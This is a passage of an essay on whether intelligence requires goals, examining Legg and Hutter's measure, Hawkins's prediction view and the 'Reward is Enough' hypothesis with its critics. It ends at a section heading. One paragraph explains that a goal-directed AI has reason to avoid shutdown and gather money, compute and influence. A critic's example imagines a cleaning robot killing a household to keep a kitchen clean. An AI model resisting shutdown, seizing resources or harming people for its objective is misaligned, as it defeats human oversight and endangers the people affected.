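# Does Intelligence Require Goals? Prediction, Curiosity and the "Reward is Enough" Hypothesis

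## What "intelligence", "goal", "reward" and "prediction" mean here

Philosophers of mind and theorists of artificial intelligence disagree about whether intelligence requires goals. On one view, intelligence is skill at achieving goals, so a system without goals cannot be intelligent. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward), takes this view and holds that a system without goals merely behaves. On the rival view, intelligence is an understanding of how the world works, which a system can have whether or not it uses it. The dispute became practical once engineers had built both capable game-playing programs, which learned by trying to win, and capable language models, which learned by predicting text. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) went further than Sutton's view requires, proposing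 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that people call intelligent.

A good part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, so the definitions need some care.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes strength, money and other advantages that help people succeed without making them cleverer. McCarthy thought that people, animals and some machines have intelligence, in many kinds and degrees. He admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

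The definition doesn't specify whose goals they are. In McCarthy's description, a planning program generates a strategy from facts about the world, facts about the particular situation and a statement of a goal. The program's user can supply that goal. An accountant who cuts a client's tax bill without caring about the bill is using intelligence in the same sense. So on McCarthy's wording, "intelligence requires goals" does not mean that an intelligent system must have purposes of its own, though people often read it that way.

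In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to turn this kind of definition into a number. They compared ten definitions by psychologists and found that they shared the idea of an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it does not fully know. They summarized this by saying that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and used the basic set-up of reinforcement learning to make the definition exact.

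In that set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a single number that measures how good the present situation is. The agent takes an action, the environment sends back a new observation and reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a robot's body counts as part of the environment. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

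In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while a guess of zero or a guess of two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

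The agent should maximise total reward over time, which can favour patience. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 a step, and then earns 1.0 a step after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers often handle this trade-off by discounting, so that later rewards count for less. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

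Their measure of an agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which enters the formula only as a policy.
- $\mu$ is one environment, including its rule for giving out reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within the limit of 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
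- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

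Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one environment, which has little weight, and fails in nearly all others. A crude learner that records which actions led to reward after each observation would score higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

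Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that choice but welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions. Different weights could change which of two agents ranks higher, but goals would still enter the measure through the reward.

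This puts the goal in the environment's rule for assigning rewards, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to it. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works inside, so the formula would apply to a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$, or to a person pressing buttons. The measure requires only a standard of success by which to score the agent.

Legg and Hutter considered an agent with no objective at all. Such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", they wrote, but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This conclusion seems hasty. A program that forecasts the weather for anyone who asks may not be pursuing anything, yet people can check its forecasts and find them useful. Legg and Hutter's argument works against an ability that never shows in any output, but such an ability is much rarer than a system without objectives.

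### Intelligence as prediction from a learned model

In *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded Palm Computing and later the brain-research company Numenta, and Blakeslee argue that the brain is predicting even when a person just looks around a familiar office and understands what is there. If a new blue coffee cup appeared on the desk, the person would notice it at once, and the brain could only pick out the cup as new if it already had expectations about the rest of the room.

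Their other example is a front door that somebody has secretly altered, perhaps by moving the knob an inch or making the door lighter. The owner would notice either change, or any of a thousand others, within seconds. Hawkins and Blakeslee propose that neurons become active before a touch, sight or sound that the brain expects, and that the brain then compares the expectation with what arrives. They think it implausible that the brain checks a list of the door's properties instead. They equate a match with understanding and say that a mismatch draws attention. They conclude that prediction is the foundation of intelligence and that behaviour is best understood as a by-product of prediction.

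A world model is internal information that lets a system predict what will happen, including what would follow from an action. In Numenta's podcast episode *Conversation with Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins argued that a system is only as intelligent as its model is good. On this view, beating people at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can always build something that does one task better. A chess machine whose only concepts are board positions and legal moves may play very well but would be unable to do anything with a coffee cup. Legg and Hutter would also not consider this machine very intelligent, though for different reasons.

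They would not agree that a model is enough for intelligence. Replying to an old definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge, they asked whether a library is intelligent, and argued that information nobody can put to effective use is mere data. This is a fair objection to equating intelligence with stored facts, but it is weaker against Hawkins, because a library makes no predictions, and a model that correctly predicts new situations does more than store facts.

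Goals do appear in Hawkins's work, but they come after models. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a system whose modules first learn models of objects and then use them to propose "goal-states". Other modules break these into simpler ones, or the motor system acts on them directly. But in the podcast Hawkins also said that animals came to need models because they moved about for a purpose. This claim about why brains evolved doesn't show that a model stops being intelligent when nothing uses it, though it does raise the possibility that systems rarely acquire rich models without having some use for them.

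The two kinds of definition overlap more than their wording suggests, because an agent cannot score well across many unfamiliar environments without predicting them. Legg and Hutter even give a case in which good prediction matters more than success. A stranger lays out $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and every "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note, "Yes" is plainly the intelligent answer, but the player doesn't know that this time it will get them shot. A dim player who says "No" survives by luck, and Legg and Hutter do not want to call that intelligence. Good expectations are therefore essential to both kinds of definition, which differ on whether acting on those expectations is part of intelligence or just something one can do with it.

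### The question that remains

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then "intelligence requires goals" is true by stipulation. No experiment could count against it, and a machine that had worked out all of physics would not count as intelligent if there were no goal by which to judge it. Hawkins's definition makes the claim false, also by stipulation.

The substantive question is whether a system can acquire and use abilities such as reasoning, planning, using language, learning quickly and solving unfamiliar problems without choosing its actions for the sake of outcomes. A further question is which kinds of training produce these abilities. In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) argue that systems with general intelligence will likely be able to pursue their own agendas. A capable system with no agenda would be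 evidence against their claim, which goes well beyond McCarthy's definition.

"Goal" has at least three meanings, and whether a system has a goal depends on which one we use. A chess program illustrates them.

A **training objective** is the quantity that training adjusts a system to raise or lower, whether or not the system represents that quantity. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the related game shogi, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training adjusted the program to raise that reward.

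A **represented goal** is an outcome that a system encodes internally and uses to choose its actions. A game-playing program has one if it looks ahead through possible moves, estimates the chance of winning from each resulting position and picks the move with the best estimate. The goal is especially plain in McCarthy's planning programs, because someone wrote it down for them.

An **attributed goal** is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program may think "it is trying to trap my bishop" and defend accordingly, even if nothing in the program corresponds to trapping bishops. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton's 2016 essay *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in understanding goals this way. On this view, for which Sutton used a thermostat as a test case,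 a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand what it does.

These can differ. Suppose a programmer trains a network only to guess which move a grandmaster made in each of a million recorded positions. Its training objective is to match the recorded moves, not to win, but opponents will still do well to treat it as trying to win. We can't tell from the training objective or the moves alone whether it also has a represented goal. We would have to examine the network's internals.

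"Goal-directed" is narrower than any of these. A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcomes they bring about, and changes its actions when circumstances change so that it still reaches the same outcome. Researchers have proposed ways to measure this.

### Prediction as a training objective

The grandmaster-guessing network learns in the same way as a language model. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, each "token", which may be only part of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that does come next and computes a penalty, called the loss. The loss is usually $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct word. It is 1 bit if that probability was one half, about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred, and zero if it was 1. The procedure then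 slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text. A language model that has had only this training, and none on instructions or reward, is called a base model.

One can always turn a loss into a reward by changing its sign. The coin game does this, and it is still a prediction task because the player's guess has no effect on the coins. In practice, though, training on a loss differs from training on a reward in two important ways. First, the loss comes from comparing the prediction with the right answer, while a reward measures how well the agent did without showing what would have been better. Second, the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, while in most reinforcement learning an action changes what happens next. An agent can therefore gain by accepting a smaller reward now for a larger one later. A base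 model in training cannot do this, because a bad guess at one word does not make the next word any easier to predict.

### Three claims about goals and reward

With these terms in place, "intelligence needs goals" and "reward is enough" separate into three claims that need different evidence.

- **Goals are necessary for intelligence.** One capable system that was not goal-directed and had no represented goal would refute this. A training objective cannot count as the goal here, because every trained system has one and the claim would become trivial.
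- **Reward maximisation is sufficient for intelligence.** Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent which learns effectively by trial and error to maximise reward would, in a rich enough environment, develop general intelligence. In a discussion that AIhub published, Sutton agreed that a similar statement of his position was "not unfair". The conjecture could be true even if prediction alone also produced intelligence.
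- **Intelligence can be described in terms of reward.** This is the reward-is-enough hypothesis itself, which Silver and colleagues state separately from their conjecture: one can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel's memory for buried nuts, for example, serves to keep hunger down. The risk is that the claim becomes empty, since for any behaviour at all somebody can invent a reward that the behaviour maximises. Silver and colleagues see this, and say they mean something stronger, namely that the abilities arise from rewards that nobody designed to elicit them.

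Silver and colleagues also warn against confusing their hypothesis with Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. Sutton's hypothesis is about what a reward can express and doesn't cover which abilities follow from pursuing that reward.

Whether intelligence requires goals matters most for safety. A system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't bring the outcome about once it is off. It has a similar reason to gain money, computing power or influence, since these help with almost any outcome. The strength of these reasons depends on the goal. A system that aims only to do whatever its overseer currently wants has much less reason to resist being stopped, and one that predicts well but pursues nothing may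 have none. People could get much of the benefit of capable machines without this particular danger only if high intelligence can exist without goals, and even then the danger could return once somebody used the predictor to choose actions. Hawkins and Blakeslee argue strongly that intelligent machines of the kind they envisage would not be a danger to humanity.

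## The "Reward is Enough" argument

For decades, researchers gave each ability its own objective. Vision systems learned to label objects, language systems learned to parse sentences, and nobody had a good way of joining the parts into one intelligent whole. Silver and colleagues, all at DeepMind, proposed in 2021 that one general objective could do the work of all the special ones. They didn't number their steps, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

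1. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, an agent can't collect much reward without perception, memory, planning, social skill and so on.
2. This is true of a great many rewards, including very simple ones, because most of the obstacles come from the environment.
3. So whatever is good at maximising almost any reward in a rich environment will have these abilities.
4. So we can understand the abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This is the reward-is-enough hypothesis.
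5. An agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to get more reward will eventually acquire every ability that it repeatedly needs.
6. People can build agents that learn this well, and can put them in rich enough environments.
7. So such agents will, in practice, develop general intelligence. This is the conjecture.

The hypothesis is about the problem an intelligent creature faces, and Silver and colleagues are explicitly agnostic about what kind of agent solves it. A newborn gazelle that runs from a lion by instinct fits the hypothesis, even though it never learned to run from lions. The conjecture is about trial and error as a method of building intelligence. Someone could accept that a squirrel's memory exists because it keeps the squirrel fed, and still doubt that a machine starting from scratch would develop memory by trying to get food.

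Neither claim requires the agent to represent reward as a goal. Reward is a training objective in the conjecture, while in the hypothesis it is only the measure on which the agent's behaviour scores well.

### Squirrels, pebbles and board games

To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about the locations so that they don't steal its store. Wind, snow, loose soil, injury and old age make this harder. Silver and colleagues argue that hunger accounts for all these abilities and explains why the squirrel has them, whereas a separate objective for each ability would not explain why. For example, the objective "distinguish crocodiles from logs" describes what a perceptual system does, but leaves out that animals die when they get it wrong. The squirrel would need much the same abilities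 if its reward were survival time, freedom from pain or number of offspring.

The pebble collector is a more extreme example. Suppose an agent gets +1 whenever it picks up a round pebble. To do this very well, it may need to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry rock and shape new pebbles, and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company. Nobody designed the reward to encourage any of this. But the example depends on the total reward having no limit, because an agent rewarded only for its first pebble could stop after picking one up.

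Both of these are thought experiments. The main real case is AlphaZero, whose only reward was the +1 or −1 at the end of each game. It began with the rules of the game and an untrained neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search through a tree of possible continuations, and then plays a move that the search favours. It plays both sides. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the choices of the search. A reward on the last move can therefore improve the first one. (It follows that even the standard example of a reward maximiser does much of its learning by prediction, though it is predicting games that depend on its own play.)

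Earlier Go programmers had split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, used a different method for each, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero had only one objective, and it discovered new openings, used surprising shapes, played safe when it was ahead, and balanced territory against influence, a trade-off nobody had formalised well. When trained on chess, the same algorithm learned things that don't exist in Go, such as keeping its pieces mobile and its king safe. Silver and colleagues add that agents trained on the score in Atari video games learned to locate objects and navigate, and that robots rewarded for successful grips learned to separate an object from its neighbours and to try again after a bad grip.

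AlphaZero is good evidence that one simple reward can produce many abilities that nobody specified. But in Go, the agent knows the rules exactly, can start again as often as it likes and gets an unambiguous result every time. "Reward is Enough" conjectures that a simple reward can do the same in the natural world, though it calls Go a simple environment and acknowledges that all its examples are far narrower than what animals face.

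### Language and imitation

Language is a harder case, because by 2021 the best results came from predicting text rather than from reward. Silver and colleagues accept that text prediction had made progress on grammar, meaning, summarising and dialogue, which researchers used to treat separately. They doubt that it is sufficient for everything people do with language. People talk while doing other things, such as carrying an awkward object together, and much of the meaning comes from the situation. They also talk to have an effect, as when a salesperson learns which phrases sell. Useful information varies with the listener, since a miner needs to hear about the stability of rocks and a farmer about soil. People also sometimes face problems, such as a new disease, for which no existing collection of text contains the right words.

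Silver and colleagues argue that an agent would learn language because language helps it get more reward. An agent that understands "danger" avoids harm, one that can say "fetch" gets a dog to bring things, and one that can negotiate gets more food. These benefits are plausible, but they aren't evidence that an agent would learn to talk in order to get them. Their paper describes no agent that learned a human language from reward alone.

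Silver and colleagues treat imitation in a similar way. Engineers usually implement it as behavioural cloning, in which a system learns to reproduce a teacher's recorded actions. A baby watching its mother has a much harder task, because it has no record of her muscle movements, sees only part of what she does, has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, and should ignore some of what it sees. People can even copy an idea without another person to watch, as when someone sees a log lying across a stream and thinks of building a bridge. Silver and colleagues speculate (their word) that reward could drive this broader kind of learning, because an agent that treats other agents as part of its environment will do better if it learns from them.

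### The case against the rivals

If reward is enough, something else might be enough too, and Silver and colleagues give short arguments against several candidates.

"Reward is Enough" objects that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. A perfect forecast of what will happen if I turn left and what will happen if I turn right doesn't tell me which way to turn. That's correct, but the paper concludes only that prediction alone can't be enough for *goal-oriented* intelligence. Hawkins, who puts the model first and its use second, could accept both the objection and the conclusion.

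Learning from human examples does supply actions, but Silver and colleagues object that the data limit what a system can learn. A system that copies people may never find solutions that no person has found, or pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Any fixed collection of recorded experience has the same problem. A million recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its beliefs and correct the mistakes that currently matter most. However, how far a system can go beyond its data is an empirical question, and Silver and colleagues offer intuitions about it but no measurements.

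"Reward is Enough" rejects the minimisation of surprise (the "free energy" theory in neuroscience) because nobody can direct it at arbitrary goals, such as checkmating an opponent. The paper's objections to prediction, imitation and surprise minimisation all assume that an intelligent system must be able to pursue whatever goal we set it. Someone who doesn't define intelligence in terms of goals can accept that all three leave something out without concluding that they can't produce intelligence.

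### Does the environment do the work?

The claim that almost any reward will do is meant as a strength of the hypothesis, but it also suggests that the reward explains little. In the same natural world, a squirrel rewarded for survival time instead of for satisfying its hunger would develop much the same abilities. But if the reward stays at "+1 for a win" and the game changes from Go to noughts and crosses, nearly all the abilities disappear. So by the paper's own account, most of the variation comes from the environment. Herbert Roitblat made a version of this objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* in July 2021, arguing that reward alone is not enough because, at a minimum, the environment also plays a role.

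Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their hypothesis mentions "an agent acting in its environment", and they say they are asking which general objective could produce all forms of intelligence, not which environment would produce the most. They also point out that human brains acquire sophisticated abilities in any culture, so the environment has to be rich, but its details matter less. This seems a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't justify the title, which leaves out the environment. Lecture slides about the paper from a 2025 course at McGill University suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better name, and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

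The reward has to be hard to get in a way that requires the abilities in question. An agent that gets +1 for every second it stays still will learn to stay still, however rich its surroundings.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises the paper's kitchen robot example on this point. Silver and colleagues say that a robot maximising cleanliness needs perception, memory, language to predict mess from conversation, and enough social skill to encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov replies that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, which would keep the kitchen clean forever. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints, and the intelligence behind them is the designer's. Glukhov also thinks it absurd to expect the robot to learn "thou shall not kill" by trial and error.

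This is a strong argument that such a robot would be unsafe, but a weaker argument that it would be unintelligent, since killing a whole household without being stopped takes considerable ability. It does refute the claim that the robot "must" develop particular abilities, because the abilities a reward produces depend on the easiest way of getting it, which people are bad at guessing in advance. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow human feedback to be part of the reward, so they could answer that the family would give the robot a low score. That helps only if the family can give the score before the robot kills them. Glukhov adds that real tasks involve conflicting aims. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) address the separate question of whether a single number can express them all.

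### Is the claim too vague to fail?

Roitblat thinks the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Silver and colleagues use "intelligence" to include perception, language, memory and social skill. We can recognise these abilities without knowing what reward anybody is maximising, so the hypothesis isn't true by definition, as it would be if "intelligence" meant only "getting a lot of reward". The claim that an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would end up learning to talk, for example, is surprising and could easily be false.

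A more serious problem is that the conjecture is vague. Suppose somebody trains an agent to collect pebbles for ten years and it never learns to talk. A defender can say that the environment wasn't rich enough, the agent wasn't powerful enough, or it hadn't finished learning. The paper gives no measure of richness and no deadline, so a defender could explain away almost any failure. The conjecture isn't meaningless, since a success would still confirm it, but the lack of a refutation shouldn't count in its favour.

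Roitblat also borrows an argument from the biologists Gould and Lewontin, who in 1979 criticised colleagues for assuming that every feature of an organism must be an adaptation. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where arches meet. The spandrels are beautifully decorated, but they exist because building arches leaves gaps, not because the architect wanted somewhere to put decorations. Some mental abilities could also be by-products, and if so, the hypothesis is wrong about them, since it covers intelligence and all its associated abilities. Glukhov offers literature, philosophy and religion as candidates, because the people who produce them often lose more than they gain. One can always propose a hidden benefit, such as social cohesion, but that means inventing a reward to fit the behaviour, which is the empty version of the hypothesis that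 Silver and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Is it behaviourism again?

Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments. In 1957 Skinner extended this explanation to language, and in 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky published a famous attack on it. One of Chomsky's examples was a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to suppose that some feature of the painting had triggered the word and that somebody had once rewarded it. But the person might have said "crooked", or something unrelated to the painting, and Skinner would have explained that response in the same way.

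Glukhov argues that *Reward is enough* repeats the behaviourist programme with new vocabulary, in which stimuli are called states, responses are called actions, and reinforcement is called reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their view of language has behaviourist origins, but say that reinforcement learning differs because the agent can construct and use internal state. Glukhov answers that even Skinner never denied that organisms have internal states. Skinner thought that these states were secondary and that the history of reinforcement explained behaviour.

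Glukhov's comparison with Skinner seems to fit the hypothesis, which explains abilities by the reward they bring and leaves open what goes on inside, but it doesn't fit the machines. AlphaZero's play depends on its estimates of who is winning and on its search through positions that haven't occurred yet, and no behaviourist would have put these at the centre of an explanation. Chomsky's complaint still applies to the squirrel, though. Once we know that squirrels bluff, we can easily say they do it because bluffing saves nuts, but we could explain whatever they did instead just as easily.

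Roitblat draws another lesson from Skinner's pigeons, which learned to peck a lit disc for grain. Researchers took many years to notice that pigeons will peck a lit disc in a dark box without any grain, so much of what looked like the effect of reward was already in the bird. Roitblat thinks the same is true of AlphaZero. Its designers gave it the rules, tree search, self-play, and a format that takes in a board position and outputs move probabilities. It didn't have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or which actions count as moves. According to Roitblat, there is no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly.

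Silver and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. "Reward is Enough" (2021) allows for innate knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. But the more knowledge designers have to build in, the less of the agent's intelligence the conjecture explains. A general agent would have to work out for itself how to represent a new problem, and AlphaZero is no evidence that reward leads to that ability.

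### Would learning find the abilities?

Even if a perfect maximiser would need an ability, a learner might never acquire it. Suppose a box of food has a lock with 20 switches, and the agent gets nothing until all 20 are in the right position. Flicking them at random has about a one in a million chance of working per attempt, or one in a trillion with 40 switches. A perfect maximiser opens the box by definition, but a learner will starve, because it gets no reward to learn from until it has opened the box.

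Silver and colleagues concede the point in principle. They don't guarantee how much experience learning takes, and they note that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments, but they conjecture that natural environments are easier to learn in. Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to an agent that can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward. Such an agent, they say, must ultimately produce whatever abilities its environment repeatedly calls for. But an agent can get stuck with behaviour that no small change improves, even though a large change would improve it greatly. Language might be an example, since the first agent to speak gains nothing if nobody understands.

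"Reward is Enough" answers that the agent doesn't have to rely on the bare reward. It can learn to estimate future reward from what it observes now, as AlphaZero does, so that it can learn from a promising position long before the game ends. It can also learn to predict observations and plan with those predictions, and it can watch other agents. These are good answers, and much of reinforcement learning works this way. But they use prediction and imitation as methods for maximising reward, so reward is "enough" only as the objective, and the agent also learns from other information.

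Some evidence suggests that reward can also teach an agent to explore. Many researchers add a bonus for trying new things because they assume that an agent pursuing only reward will settle for the first decent option. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents without this bonus still learned to gather information, provided that the environment had recurring structure and the agent had enough memory to use what it found. The researchers had expected that agents would also need to connect actions with much later rewards, but the results for that were less clear. Reward alone can therefore sometimes be enough for exploration, but this again depends on the environment and the agent's design.

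*Agent-centric learning* (2025) argues that rewards for specific tasks do not lead agents to develop the general internal representations they would need for open-ended problems. In one of its examples, an agent rewarded for reaching the next room keeps trying to walk through the wall.

Roitblat's broader objection is that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse put in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. This is true of bodies, but it proves less about minds than Roitblat suggests. Every move AlphaZero made was available from the start, but its openings were new, because a sequence of old actions can be a new strategy. Glukhov similarly claims that optimisation could find crude ways of protecting a message from errors, such as sending it several times, but never block codes, which add a short summary that the receiver can use to repair damage. The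 only support for this claim is that Glukhov can't imagine optimisation finding such codes.

### What evolution shows

Natural selection is the obvious precedent, since it has no plan and, at a high level of abstraction, only one criterion, yet it led to human beings. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward among many. Evolution then accounts for the brain a baby is born with, and trial-and-error learning within a lifetime, driven by the animal's internal rewards, helps to account for the adult brain.

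Glukhov objects that reproductive success is not the goal of evolution. Most genetic change is neutral, improvements in one trait tend to worsen another, and evolution has no direction towards complexity or intelligence. Plants are the most successful organisms by total mass, with bacteria a distant second. Primates have moved away from maximum reproduction, usually having one or two young at a time rather than a litter.

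The point about primates isn't very convincing, since a few well-tended offspring may leave more descendants than many neglected ones. Plants are a much bigger problem for the argument, because they live in the same rich world as we do, under the same criterion, and do extremely well without perceiving crocodiles, planning or using language. So a rich environment doesn't force every successful organism to be intelligent, as step 1 seems to require. Silver and colleagues can reply that an agent's body and machinery limit what it can do, and that a plant does well for a plant. But then the relevant environment is a particular niche, and some niches in a rich world require almost no intelligence.

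Evolution therefore supports the weaker claim that selection on a single criterion *can* lead to general intelligence. We can infer little from it about how often this happens, and it gives us no reason to expect it to happen quickly, since evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Evolution also differs from the process in the conjecture, in which a single agent learns from its own experience.

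### A theorem about what capable agents must know

Most of the argument so far rests on examples, but there is now a proof of something close to step 3 for one particular ability. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent can succeed at many different multi-step tasks without having learned how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents can't avoid having one, under these assumptions:

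- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment, and there is no randomness in how it chooses.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals ("get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher") or a choice between several sequences. The longest sequence has $n$ sub-goals.
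- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any agent could have. $\delta$ is the failure rate.

The proof gives a method for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and we don't know this number but the agent is perfect ($\delta = 0$). We ask the agent to push the door ten times and let it choose whether success means the door opening *at most* $r$ times or *more than* $r$ times. Its first move commits it to one of these. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its best option is to pick the more likely outcome.

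When $r$ is 6, the door has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so the agent picks "more than". When $r$ is 7, the door has about a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent switches to "at most". From this switch, we can infer that the probability that a push opens the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With more pushes we could narrow this range, and by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, we could reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

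For an imperfect agent the switching point is blurred, but Richens and colleagues showed that the error stays within a limit:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $p$ is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate extracted from the agent. Suppose the true probability is one half. If the agent has a failure rate of 10% on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. With up to 1,001 sub-goals, the maximum error falls to about 0.02. Even an agent with a 90% failure rate on goals with up to 1,001 sub-goals would give an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability. But a very capable agent can still know little about rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times larger than a tiny probability.

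Agents that optimize only for the next step are also an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract any information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately. Such an agent can choose the best action without estimating how good it is.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals.

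Two later papers loosened the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. The first extension requires a failure rate below one half, because above that an agent could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes finds the second a little odd, because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that good average performance is enough, and stressed that a set of tasks can only force an agent to learn the distinctions that the tasks test.

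Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The goals in the proof are also rather special. Choosing between "at most seven" and "more than seven" is a bet on a frequency, and Nayebi calls such choices bets, so it's not very surprising that an agent that bets well encodes the odds. More interestingly, any agent competent at *all* goals up to a certain length must be competent at these too.

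The theorem supports the reward-is-enough argument's step from performance to ability, but only for prediction. Richens and colleagues suggest that it could go further, because a good model can support planning, reasoning about uncertainty and understanding others. They also suggest that animals that had to solve simple navigation tasks on the first attempt or die would have needed such a model, even without any special pressure from social life. But the theorem assumes an agent that is already capable, so it doesn't support the conjecture that trial and error will produce one.

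Another gap is that the theorem assumes an agent that can pursue any goal we give it, while Silver and colleagues start from a single reward such as hunger or pebbles. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much we learn about an environment by finding out which policy is best for one reward in it. If we initially know nothing about the environment, and the policy has no memory and no randomness, the answer is exactly $n \log m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so a perfect maximiser of one reward can know almost nothing about how its environment works.

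Silver and colleagues would presumably reply that an environment with 20 states is not rich, and that in a rich one a single reward leads to many sub-goals, as an animal's need to survive leads it to forage, fight and flee. If that's right, the agent faces something like the variety of goals that the theorem requires. The argument depends most on this step, and so far only examples support it.

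## Which goals a reward signal can express

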